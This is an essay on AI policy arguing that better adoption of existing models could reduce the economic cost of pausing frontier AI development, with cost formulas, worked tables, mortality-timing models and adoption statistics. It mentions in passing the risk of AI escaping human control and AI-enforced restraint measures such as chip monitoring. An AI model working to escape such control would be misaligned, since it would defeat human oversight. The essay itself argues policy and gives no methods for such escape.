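# Lowering the cost of AI restraint by getting more value from existing models

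## What is the argument?

Capability restraint is the deliberate slowing, limiting or steering of the development of more capable AI for the sake of safety. Its supporters want time to learn how to prevent AI systems from escaping human control or helping somebody build a biological weapon. Opponents object that restraint would forgo whatever stronger AI would have brought to medicine, science or incomes in that time. Restraint has gained powerful backers, including Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who supports it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). One proposal for reducing the loss from restraint is to get more value from existing AI.

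A hypothetical group of ten hospitals pays for a general-purpose language model, which its doctors use to tidy up letters and summarize articles. The model has no access to patient records, nobody has checked which of its errors would matter in a discharge summary, and half the nurses never log in. The group could wait for the developer's next model, which will probably make fewer mistakes in the same letters. Or it could get more from the current model by connecting it to the records, writing procedures for checking its output, and training the staff, and it could buy a separate program that reads mammograms. This would take a lot of work, some of which AI could do, but it wouldn't require a more capable general model. Similarly, a software firm's programmers might use a coding model just to complete lines of code when the same model could run the tests and fix the failures.

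The model the hospitals might wait for would be a *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers *train* such a model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its output improves. Running the finished model to do work is *inference*. *Sub-frontier AI* covers everything the hospitals could use without a further advance in the most capable general models: existing models, cheaper models below the frontier, and *specialized systems*, which engineers build for one domain, such as mammograms or protein structure. The name is a little misleading because it also includes today's best model, since using that model requires no further advance. *AI labor* is work that AI systems do in place of human workers or alongside them.

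The *cost of restraint* is the value that more capable AI would have provided during the period of restraint, minus the value that people get without it. The proposal would lower this cost by getting more value from existing models.

### Restraint among the "security factors"

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity, has thought at length about how AI labor could support restraint. His *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) starts from a deliberately crude picture. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it could build and deploy safely. The developer's task is to keep its frontier within its safety range.

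Three "security factors" bear on the task. Safety progress widens the range, for instance through research on controlling what an AI system is motivated to do. Risk evaluation tracks where the frontier and the range lie, using forecasts and tests for dangerous capabilities. Capability restraint holds the frontier back when it would otherwise leave the range. Carlsmith compares the situation to an expedition in a dark cave where patches of slime give off poison gas when touched. A heat lamp melts the slime safely (safety progress), a weak flashlight shows some of it (risk evaluation), and the explorers must be able to stand still until the lamp has melted it (restraint). Carlsmith also adds "backdrop capacity", a catch-all for how well a civilization functions, including its wealth and growth, its health and education, the quality of its institutions, and its ability to settle conflicts.

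In the next essay of the series, *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes how AI labor could strengthen each factor, including four ways it could strengthen restraint. AI forecasts and advice could make individual developers more cautious by showing them the likely consequences of a given step. AI could help rivals coordinate by finding deals that suit both sides and designing commitments that each can check. It could improve enforcement through monitoring devices on chips, inspections that protect trade secrets, better export controls, or cyber operations that shut down a dangerous project. Finally, it could shape "broader attitudes and incentives", for example through communication about the risks.

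A commenter on that essay objected that the scheme sorts the worries people voice about AI, and that the real problem may divide differently. The commenter also asked whose frontier and whose safety range it describes, since humanity's survival depends on everybody's. Carlsmith agreed that there was a danger in relying too much on the existing debate, but kept the scheme because it was simple. The question of "whose" also applies to the cost of restraint. Society, AI companies and states each give up different things, and a measure that reduces the loss for one can leave the others' losses unchanged.

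Using AI labor to connect a model to hospitals' patient records fits most naturally under attitudes and incentives, because it changes what patients, firms and ministers would give up by waiting, rather than negotiating treaties or monitoring chips. *Paths and waystations* already includes protests, boycotts, withdrawals of investment and public wariness of AI products under that heading, all of which put outside pressure on developers. A public that has good AI medicine and feels no urgent need for the next model would put a gentler pressure of the same sort on them. The hospital work also belongs under backdrop capacity, since Carlsmith lists better health and greater abundance there.

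This second placement is awkward for the argument. Carlsmith expects AI labor to improve backdrop capacity in many ways, but considers the effect on the risk of losing control diffuse, and doubts that safety-minded people should actively work on it. Carlsmith has a similar doubt about a neighboring idea, that well-behaved AI systems competing in the economy leave less money and influence for rogue ones to seize. Anyone defending wider deployment as a safety measure therefore needs to point to something more specific than general flourishing. The argument from deployment offers a specific causal route, in which better use of existing models reduces what is lost by waiting and so weakens the pressure on developers, though whether this route exists is a factual question.

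The deployment argument would at least avoid one difficulty. In a later essay on restraint, Carlsmith observes that restraint is an especially political problem. It depends on the interests and decisions of people and institutions, so it is plausibly harder to apply large amounts of AI labor to it than to technical research. On the deployment argument, nobody has to automate politics, because the AI labor goes into hospitals and software firms, where customers will pay for it, and the political effect follows from the change in people's interests.

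The same essay contains Carlsmith's most direct support for the argument. Any plan for restraint has to address harmless uses of AI and "green-lighting", the approval of further development once it is safe enough. Carlsmith thinks that plans with no serious provision for these are "less likely to be adopted", but offers no data for this and concedes in a footnote that it isn't obvious, because "just shut it all down" is simpler and may be closer to what many members of a coalition for restraint want. Carlsmith also thinks that narrower or less autonomous systems, often called tool AI, could in principle provide many of the benefits of more dangerous systems, but guesses that the trade-offs will be worse than advocates of tool AI hope.

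There is some sign that people would support restraint that keeps AI's benefits. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the AI company employees who signed a 2026 letter on slowing automated AI development mostly want better chatbots, doctors and science, and do not want superintelligence. This is one commentator's interpretation of other people's motives, but the preference he describes is the one the deployment argument is meant to satisfy.

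### The argument step by step

Two publications from 2026 come close to stating the whole argument. In *Many Benefits of AGI Could Still Be Realized In A Pause*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026) argues that only a small part of AI work is deeply dangerous. That part is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, and closely related work such as hardware design. Models become good at whatever their developers buy data and practice tasks for. Money spent on automating AI research is therefore unavailable for biology or materials science, and a pause confined to the dangerous work would free it.

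Millidge adds that the unrestrained path might not bring the quick benefits for everyone that people tend to imagine, because companies in the middle of recursive self-improvement would want all the computing power they could get and could outbid hospitals and laboratories for it. The restrained world might even be ahead for a while. The companies could also go on selling AI for every other purpose, so the pause would not destroy them, and they would lose perhaps their strongest reason to break it. Millidge concedes that the restrained path falls behind in the long run, and that such a selective pause is much harder to enforce than a cap on computing power, since inspectors would have to watch what goes into each large training run. The reasoning about how companies would redirect their money is plausible but untested.

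The policy version of the argument comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. In *Should we pace AI self-improvement* (2026), Fist and Khan argue that a temporary limit on automated AI research need not slow innovation as a whole, because talent and computing power could move into spreading AI through other fields, including the development of applied tools like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. They want policy to give companies an incentive to make this move, which suggests that they do not count on it happening by itself.

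Both proposals redirect the developers' people and chips. The full argument also makes use of the models themselves, as workers who help with adoption. It runs as follows:

1. Existing models could contribute far more than their users now obtain from them. The difference is the *adoption gap*.
2. AI labor can release a good part of this unused value, sooner or more cheaply than human labor alone.
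3. Specialized systems can add value that existing general models do not supply.
4. These gains narrow the gap between what people have on the restrained path and what they would have had on the unrestrained one.
5. A narrower gap weakens the pressure to advance the frontier, which makes restraint easier to adopt and to sustain.

Comparing users of the same model is the most direct test of the first premise. If well-organized hospitals get several times as much value from a model as ordinary ones do, or if better software around the model improves its results without new training, then some of the model's value is going unused. Low usage is weaker evidence, because staff may be ignoring a model that is no good at their work.

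The second premise depends on what is slowing adoption. AI can write the code that connects a model to a hospital's records system and draft the staff training material, but this helps much less if the hospital is waiting for its lawyers, its insurer or a regulator. Useful evidence would be trials in which AI does the adoption work and records of where adoption projects stalled.

Testing the third premise requires comparing specialized systems and frontier models on the same task. It also requires checking how the specialized systems were built. A system built on top of the newest general model, or with a lot of help from it, may stop improving when frontier development stops.

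Premise 4 is the hardest to observe, because one of the two paths it compares never happens, and it is also where the argument most easily goes wrong. Suppose the hospitals gain a great deal by connecting their present model to the records. They could connect next year's model in the same way, and might gain more from it. Fuller use would then raise the value of both paths, and the gap between them could shrink, stay the same or grow. Even solid proof of large gains from existing models therefore does not establish the premise. Establishing it requires evidence about the gap, such as tasks where a stronger model adds little once the present one is properly set up.

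The last premise is about how several parties behave. Patients may lose almost nothing by waiting while a developer loses the sales that its investors expect. A government may see its hospitals thrive and still fear what a rival state is building. The kind of restraint also matters. A developer that holds back alone (*unilateral* restraint) can lose its customers to competitors, but that loss mostly disappears if all the relevant developers hold back together (*collective* restraint). Relevant evidence includes what customers buy, what companies fund and how governments act toward their rivals. A survey that found people content with today's AI would be weak evidence unless their contentment changed what developers and ministers do.

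### The rival claim

A critic can accept the first three premises and draw the opposite conclusion, that success with existing models increases both the demand for stronger ones and the money to build them. Once the hospital group has rebuilt its work around a model, it has a budget for AI, staff who know where the model fails, and systems ready to connect to its successor. Its fees go to a developer that can spend them on the next training run. *We Should Slow Down*, an essay from August 2026, describes the leading companies as driven by market competition and by the need to pay off debts and justify valuations. More revenue from present models does not obviously relieve any of these pressures. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* argues that, with AI somewhat stronger than today's, the more economically valuable AI becomes, the greater the temptation to keep going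 and the harder the industry's lobbyists will fight a pause. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, which leans toward the opponents of a pause, argues that as AI accounts for a larger share of economic growth, stopping AI comes closer to stopping growth.

The point about growth is a stronger argument against a ban on AI than against restraint at the frontier, which would leave existing systems running and contributing to output. It becomes a strong argument against restraint too if growth depends on models steadily improving as well as being used more widely. *Pausing AI at human level* also offers a counterargument to the point about lobbying. The public already dislikes AI, and if AI takes people's jobs, their anger may create enough political will for a pause to outweigh the economic incentive to continue. Wide deployment would then help restraint by causing resentment, and a government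 that relied on this resentment to achieve restraint would have little reason to make deployment go well.

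## What does restraint cost, and when does fuller use of existing AI reduce it?

Part of the disagreement over fuller use comes down to arithmetic. Write $B_F(t)$ for the benefits that people get from AI in year $t$ if frontier development continues, and $B_R(t)$ for what they get in the same year under restraint. The cost of restraint over $T$ years is the sum of the yearly differences:

$$C(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{B_F(t) - B_R(t)}{(1+r)^t}$$

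The divisor discounts later years at the rate $r$, so at 3% a benefit of 100 one year from now counts as about 97. $B_F$ is net of any harm that stronger models do, such as through layoffs or cyberattacks. The formula leaves out the catastrophe that restraint might prevent, so that the cost of restraint can be weighed against it.

Stopping the sum at year $T$ somewhat understates the cost of restraint. A country that resumes frontier development after a two-year pause is still behind where it would have been, and its losses continue until it catches up. It might catch up quickly if chips and research methods accumulated during the pause (an *overhang*), but that would be the kind of rapid jump in capability that supporters of restraint want to avoid.

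### Who bears the cost

The two $B$s also depend on whose benefits we count. For society, they include better health, higher incomes and saved time, whoever gets them. For a company, they are its profits and its share price, which investors' expectations support. For a state, they are its citizens' welfare, its tax revenue and its strength relative to its rivals, which doesn't increase when every country gains equally.

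The costs of restraint to society and to developers can move in opposite directions. Suppose that in one year, hospitals and other customers get 40 units of value from existing models under restraint, and would have got 37.5 from newer ones. Society is 2.5 units better off for having waited. But by that year several developers can supply models of the older generation, and competition limits their fees to 20% of the 40 units, or 8 units. The sole maker of a new model could have kept 30% of 37.5, or 11.25 units. That developer is 3.25 units worse off even though its customers are better off, and it would lose even more if it held back alone.

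The percentages are invented, but the pattern matters because developers and governments decide whether the next training run goes ahead. A lower cost of restraint to society affects their decisions only if it changes their incentives, for instance because customers won't pay extra for the next model or voters stop asking for it.

### A worked example

The 40 and the 37.5 come from a simple model in which value equals capability multiplied by the share of it that people use. Economists reason similarly. Anton Korinek, an economist at Anthropic, said in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model* (2026) that AI that can do amazing things has no economic effect if nobody uses it. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) builds a forecasting model of the American economy that starts from how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it on those tasks,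 and how much they gain per task.

Suppose capability is 100 under restraint and 150 without it, where each number is the value the model would yield if everybody used it for everything it can do. This reading is safer because, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, AI capability has no scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement.

Suppose the existing model could provide 100 units of value and a stronger one 150. If people use 20% of what either model offers, they get 20 units under restraint and 30 without it, so restraint costs them 10. If a major adoption effort doubles use to 40% on both paths, they get 40 under restraint, which is more than the stronger model would have given them before. But they would get 60 without restraint, so the cost doubles to 20, and the proportional loss is still a third. Whether this counts as progress for restraint depends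 on what people compare it with. Someone who compares it with last year will feel well served, while an investor considering what the next model could earn will see more to gain than before.

The result changes if use differs between the paths. Connecting a model to patient records, learning where it errs and retraining staff all take time, and a new model may make some of this work obsolete. Suppose restraint gives people time to reach 40% use, while on the other path each new model lowers use to 25%. The restrained path then yields 40 and the other 37.5, so restraint has no cost that year. In general, if the stronger model is some number of times as capable, restraint has no cost in a given year when use under restraint is at least that many times as high as use without it. Here the stronger model is 1.5 times as capable, so use under restraint must be at least 1.5 times 25%, or 37.5%.

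This advantage runs out, because nobody can use more than 100% of a model. In the table below, capability grows by 50% each year without restraint while use stays at 25%. With restraint, use climbs from 40% to 80%. The figures ignore discounting.

| Year | Value under restraint | Value without restraint | Cost that year | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 × 40% = 40 | 150 × 25% = 37.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
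| 2 | 100 × 55% = 55 | 225 × 25% = 56.3 | 1.3 | −1.3 |
| 3 | 100 × 70% = 70 | 337.5 × 25% = 84.4 | 14.4 | 13.1 |
| 4 | 100 × 80% = 80 | 506.3 × 25% = 126.6 | 46.6 | 59.7 |

With these numbers, a two-year pause loses no value overall, but a four-year pause loses a lot. Both results depend on the assumption that new models keep use down at 25%, which probably favors restraint too much. The hospital group's link to its records system should also work with the next model, though its list of typical errors might not, since a new model makes different ones. A stronger model could even be easier to use, because it needs less careful instruction and less checking. If it reached 50% use in its first year, the comparison would be 40 with the pause against 75 with the new model.

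People can also lose little from restraint when a task's value has a ceiling. Once a model turns a doctor's dictation into a letter without mistakes, a better model can't improve the letter. If the ceiling is 110, then at 40% use on both paths people get 40 under restraint and 44 without it. They lose 4, compared with 20 in the example without a ceiling. If the ceiling is 100 or lower, they lose nothing. A single task is more likely to have a ceiling than a whole hospital, which will still want help with diagnosis once its letters are in order. A whole economy probably has no such ceiling.

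Fuller use, however large, therefore reduces the cost of restraint only in certain cases. One is when it brings gains that people would not have had without restraint, for example because engineers who would have trained the next model work on hospital software instead. The others are when there is a limit to how well a task can be done, so better models would add little, and when new models would otherwise keep making integration work obsolete.

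### People who die during the delay

Some opponents of restraint care most about the people who will die waiting for better medicine, and units of value leave those deaths out. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) starts from the 170,000 people who die every day and compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He counts only the interests of people alive now.

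In its simplest form the choice is to launch superintelligence at once or never. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. If it goes well, Bostrom assumes, medicine holds everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, with probability $x$, everybody dies immediately. Launching raises average life expectancy when

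$$(1-x)\cdot 1400 > 40,$$

that is, whenever $x$ is below about 97%. This is a statement about expected years of life, and many people would refuse such a gamble with far better odds. Bostrom goes on to versions in which extra centuries count for less than the years people already expect to have.

The versions with a choice of launch date are more relevant to restraint. During each year of waiting, some people die of ordinary causes, but safety research also has time to lower the chance that the launch kills everyone. For most starting risks and rates of safety progress, the best delay is a single-digit number of years. Very fast progress favors an early launch because the danger is soon gone, and so does very slow progress, because waiting reduces the danger so little. Bostrom then assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers can work with the finished system. In many of these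 scenarios, the best policy is to finish the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it widely, which supports restraint later but partly counts against restraint today.

The mathematician Häggström read Bostrom's paper as a case for acceleration and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom presents it as one perspective among several, and an analysis that includes future generations is still to come. Carlsmith includes future people when weighing the same trade-off and is more favorable to delay. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, an average risk of 0.75%. For civilization as a whole, Carlsmith assumes a 10% chance per century of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war, which is roughly 0.1% a year. If safe superintelligence would eliminate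 both risks, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of losing control of AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on the relative weight given to individuals and civilization. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily achieve this each year for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

A short calculation shows where the threshold comes from. Let $p$ be the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens now, $m$ the background risk during one more year of waiting, and $\Delta$ the amount by which that year lowers $p$. Launching now succeeds with probability $1-p$. Waiting succeeds with probability $(1-m)(1-p+\Delta)$, because a person must first survive the year. Waiting is better when

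$$\Delta > \frac{m(1-p)}{1-m}.$$

With $m$ at 0.75% and $p$ at 20%, the year must lower the risk by about 0.6 percentage points. With $p$ at 50%, it must lower the risk by only about 0.4 points, because surviving until the launch is worth less when the launch is more dangerous.

Bostrom and Carlsmith differ partly because of a modeling choice. Bostrom's timing models use a constant annual death rate, which is one in 40, or 2.5%, if people have 40 years left on average. That is more than three times Carlsmith's 0.75%, which matches the actual 170,000 deaths a day. Real death rates are low for most people now alive and rise as they age, so the constant rate overstates how many people would die in the first few years of a delay, which are the years in dispute.

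Existing AI can affect both calculations by lowering the background risk of death. If better use of today's models halved the death rate, the yearly gain in safety needed to justify a delay would halve as well. Carlsmith says directly that tools short of superintelligence strengthen the case for slowing down if they reduce deaths during the slowdown. Both calculations rest on the assumption that superintelligence would prevent most deaths anyway, so without a delay it would have saved most of the patients whom existing models save during one. Fuller use of existing models therefore improves the outcome with restraint but barely changes the outcome without it.

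Bostrom gives an example of how large the effect could be. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. If death rates fell in the same proportion, five years at today's rate and 45 years at a tenth of it would carry the same risk of death as 9.5 years at today's rate. People could change their minds before the improvement arrived, because a foreseeable fall in mortality already lengthens the life they can expect without superintelligence.

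Yet Bostrom doubts that such a fall will come quickly. Most deaths today are from age-related and other medical conditions, and new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. Nearly superintelligent systems might also make the world more dangerous, for instance by helping somebody produce a bioweapon, and Bostrom thinks a sudden change for the worse is more likely than one for the better. Carlsmith has a similar worry about biology. If the danger rises during the slowdown, and safe superintelligence would have removed it, each year of waiting does more harm.

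Even complete success in medicine would not remove the pressure to launch superintelligence. In Bostrom's model, if mortality drops at the start of the final pause to the level superintelligence would achieve, the best pause gets longer, but not dramatically so at a 3% discount rate. Safety research has made its fastest gains by then, and people still want the better life that superintelligence promises. At a 1.5% discount rate the waits are longer, especially where the initial risk is very high. Bostrom also notes that people who are old, sick or poor have reason to prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable. Using existing AI to help those groups first would benefit the people with the strongest reasons for impatience.

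### How fast the frontier moves

Superintelligence may be some way off, and a restraint agreement would first hold back ordinary new models. The loss depends on how much better those models would have been than existing ones. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures progress by *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled human needs. In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

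A year's pause forgoes models that can handle tasks a little over three times as long at the older pace, or about ten times as long at the newer one. The best public models reach 27 hours on METR's new tasks with checkable answers, so if the newer trend held, a year's pause would delay models that can do tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. A one-month pause would forgo a gain of about 21%, compared with 10% at the older pace.

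If value rose in proportion to time horizon, fuller use could not keep up. A model ten times better, at 25% use, would still deliver more value than an existing model used fully. So it matters a lot whether the trend is real and whether longer horizons bring proportionally more value.

The trend looks solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, including tasks that some people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statistician Fithian (2026), used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test whether multiplying task length by a given factor always adds the same amount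 of difficulty. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time, so a model can go from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range the relationship is close to regular, so the recent doublings, at horizons of many hours, did not benefit from the easier stretch.

The case for inferring value from time horizons is much weaker. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than real paid work, which tends to involve other people and has no automatic score. AI performance was substantially lower when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm. The November update added tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of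 the model-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a harsher comparison, between estimates on METR's scale and data that OpenAI and Google have published on AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the estimated task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI recorded and 41 times what Google did. OpenAI's internal figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Naam derived the estimates from models' scores on another capability index, so the conversion may explain some of the gap, and the comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less. It still suggests that a tenfold rise in time horizon would bring much less than a tenfold rise in useful work, at least for firms with similar tasks.

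Faster progress clearly increases the capability given up with each month of waiting, and increases the value given up by a smaller, unknown amount. It may also reduce the value lost by waiting. If a much better model arrives every few months, the hospital group has less time to fit its procedures to one model before the next replaces it, which makes the reset in the worked example more plausible. The group could lose less to resets by integrating only every third model, but it would then benefit less from the faster progress.

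### Estimates of the cost of a pause

In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (September 2026) asked how much benefit people would lose per unit of time if frontier training stopped or slowed sharply, which is the quantity the formula describes. Guthmann had not seen a great analysis of this question. In Guthmann's restrained scenario, everybody has access to a model as good as Anthropic's Fable or OpenAI's Astra, and developers can still adjust it each year with perhaps a hundredth of the original training compute. They can also improve the *scaffolding*, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a procedure to follow, and companies can reorganize their work and run their data centers more efficiently. Guthmann wanted to know how much more slowly GDP and AI capability would grow in this scenario over one year, five years or longer.

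The sketch corrects a simplification in the worked example, which kept capability under restraint at exactly 100. Better scaffolding would gradually raise it. Developers on the unrestrained path could use most of the same improvements, so again the gap between the two paths need not shrink.

Economic forecasts give a rough idea of what restraint could cost, although they compare a world with AI to one without it, and a pause would leave existing AI running. Korinek and colleagues modeled three scenarios for the United States, in which GDP in 2030 is 1.6% (modest), 8.3% (substantial) or 32% (extreme) higher than without AI. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), people use AI for 4% of the economy's tasks in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and nearly a third in the extreme one. The researchers attach no probabilities to the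 scenarios, but when they surveyed 10,980 American adults and fed the median answers into the model, the result was close to the substantial scenario. In the extreme scenario, the GDP gain overstates what people would give up, because unemployment also reaches nearly 12%.

In an earlier study reported by TIME, Anthropic researchers estimated that the models of that time could by themselves add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth if they spread fully through the economy within a decade. Over four years that compounds to about 7%. Comparing this with the scenarios is crude, since the two studies use different methods and adoption rarely proceeds at an even pace. Still, it suggests that a country that exercised restraint but made full use of existing models would lose nothing by 2030 compared with the modest scenario, about one percentage point compared with the substantial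 one, and around three quarters of the gain in the extreme one. The cost of a pause therefore depends heavily on which scenario it prevents, and people who expect the extreme one have a much stronger reason to resist a pause.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way but think double-digit growth is unlikely soon. It would require, among other things, fast automation across the whole economy, continued heavy spending on the things AI automates, and buyers for the extra output, and they doubt that all the conditions will hold. For the next 10 to 15 years, they consider growth of 4–5% a year a much more reasonable baseline than 10% or more. Growth is now about 2%. If a one-year pause moved the whole growth path back by a year, GDP would be about 4–5% lower at their baseline rate and about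 13% lower at 15% growth. Both figures are too high for a pause that leaves existing AI in use, because the ordinary 2% and some of the extra growth would still occur. Because of long lags, much of the loss would also appear years after the pause ended, beyond the period the formula covers.

The most direct numerical estimate comes from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University. The paper models a frontier lab that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. It covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, the lab uses half its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, and the chance of an irreversible loss of control is 75%.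 These inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not measurements.

Gan's main alternative is "learn then replay", in which the lab first puts all its compute into safety research and then repeats the full-speed path some months late. Growth in compute partly offsets the delay. Compute doubles every six months, so a lab that starts a year late has four times as much and can follow the original research path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. In the version designed to work even if safety research is fairly unproductive, all the spare compute goes to safety, the risk of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from AI services over five years. If safety research is as productive as the forecasters' judgments imply, 7.5 months of initial safety research is enough and the loss is 4.1%.

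These losses look small beside such a fall in risk, but the 13% includes the whole value of the first two years. Customers would have no AI services during those years, which barely affects the five-year total because services grow so fast that the early years contribute little to it. The ten hospitals would have to disconnect their model and go back to writing their own letters. This is probably the version of restraint furthest from the deployment argument and the most likely to turn customers against restraint. Gan's model also leaves out the behavior of rivals, apart from a 12-month limit on the delay, and has no variable for how well customers use what they buy.

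Gan describes another rule that fits the argument better, a pause on research during which all compute serves customers. In the model, the value of services at a given capability rises with the square root of the compute behind them, so moving the customers' share from 45% to 100% would immediately raise that value by about half. The restrained path would stay ahead until better models on the other path overtook it. Only the pause makes this gain possible. But the lab would have no compute left for safety research, so it would end the pause knowing no more about how to make the next model safe. If it gave the freed compute to safety research instead, the customers' share would stay at 45%, and any extra value from existing models would have to come from using them better.

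## How much value is unused in existing models, and can AI labor release it?

The case for getting more from existing models depends on the size of the adoption gap. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) calls much the same thing the "capability overhang" and urges the world to track it. The name is unfortunate because this gap has little to do with the overhang that a pause can create.

### Evidence of a gap

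A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and the number of *tokens* (pieces of words) it writes in doing so roughly indicates how demanding the request was. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compares these token counts among subscribers to the same $20-a-month plan. A user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. OpenAI's employees averaged 15 times as many as the typical subscriber. Among regular users of the version for large companies, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning.

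These figures measure how much reasoning people use, not how much value they get from it. A tax lawyer may need seven times as much reasoning as someone looking for recipes, who would gain nothing from more. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in adoption, and it uses the same document to offer governments training schemes, startup programs and health partnerships.

The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), suspects the problem is weak demand. Many people open ChatGPT once or twice a week and have no idea what else to ask it. He thinks talk of a gap looks like "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit". If that is right, existing models have little unused value to release for these users, and it may take a better model to interest them. Evans thinks OpenAI is betting on this, since it hopes advertising will pay for giving free users its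 newest and most expensive models.

Looking at tasks instead of users avoids part of this problem. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic took a 2023 study that rated whether a language model could make each task in an occupation at least twice as fast, and checked which of those tasks people already do at work with Claude, Anthropic's model. In computer and mathematical jobs, the study rated 94% of tasks as feasible to speed up this much, and Claude covered 33%. The 33% is on the low side, because a task that people do with Claude's help counts half as much as one they hand over completely, and use of ChatGPT and other rivals doesn't count. The ratings are only judgments of what is feasible, but they seem decent, since 97% of the tasks that appeared in Claude's traffic were ones the 2023 study had marked as feasible.

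*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) replaced the ratings with a simulation. A language model played a worker, split each task into steps and estimated how much time a chatbot would save on each step. It predicted that a chatbot would save at least a quarter of the time on 7,159 tasks, 79% of which had little or no recorded Claude use. No real workers timed themselves, and a small occupation could fall below the usage threshold even if everybody in it used AI. Still, the simulation produced more conservative estimates than a rating method. It found that AI could save substantial time on at least half the tasks in 47% of occupations, compared with 69% of occupations under the rating method.

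Use of Claude's chat service is spreading beyond the most common tasks. The top ten tasks made up 24% of use in November 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) and 19% in February 2026 (The Decoder).

Company earnings are a less precise measure. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026. Among organizations that use AI, 44% are scaling it across the enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier. Only 37% of respondents say AI has had any effect on earnings, about the same as before, although 80% say it makes them personally more productive. Either people overestimate their own gains or the hours they save don't show up in earnings.

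In the survey, 6% of respondents credit AI with at least 5% of earnings and call its value significant. Nearly three-quarters of them say their organization has fundamentally redesigned its workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. Since all these firms can buy much the same models, the difference suggests that the others could get more value from those models by redesigning their workflows, as the deployment argument assumes. But the group contains only 92 people, their results are self-reported, and a firm that already profits from AI can afford more redesign. McKinsey also sells advice on this kind of redesign.

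Existing models very probably have unused value, but tokens, task counts and survey answers don't convert into money, so the amount to enter in the cost formula is still a guess.

### Why the value lags

Programmers adopted AI early and use it heavily, so software gives the best evidence of what happens after a model has done its part. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who took up an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. Developers using all generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, recorded 180% more changes to their code and worked on 50% more projects, but put out only 30% more releases, the finished versions that people can install.

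Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by weak links. Somebody still has to review the changes, fit them together and decide that a version is ready. They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between AI output and human effort is 0.25, meaning that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model shows how severe this is. Let $X$ be the amount of code and $H$ the amount of human review, with equal weights. An elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of $1 - 1/0.25 = -3$, so output is

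$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

If $X$ and $H$ both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. Doubling both code and review doubles output. The equal weights are only illustrative, but whatever the weights, once code is plentiful, more AI labor raises output far more by reviewing code than by writing it.

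A finished product still needs users. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps have appeared in the big app stores since mid-2025, but people did not spend more time on new apps overall, judging by ratings and downloads in each app's first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

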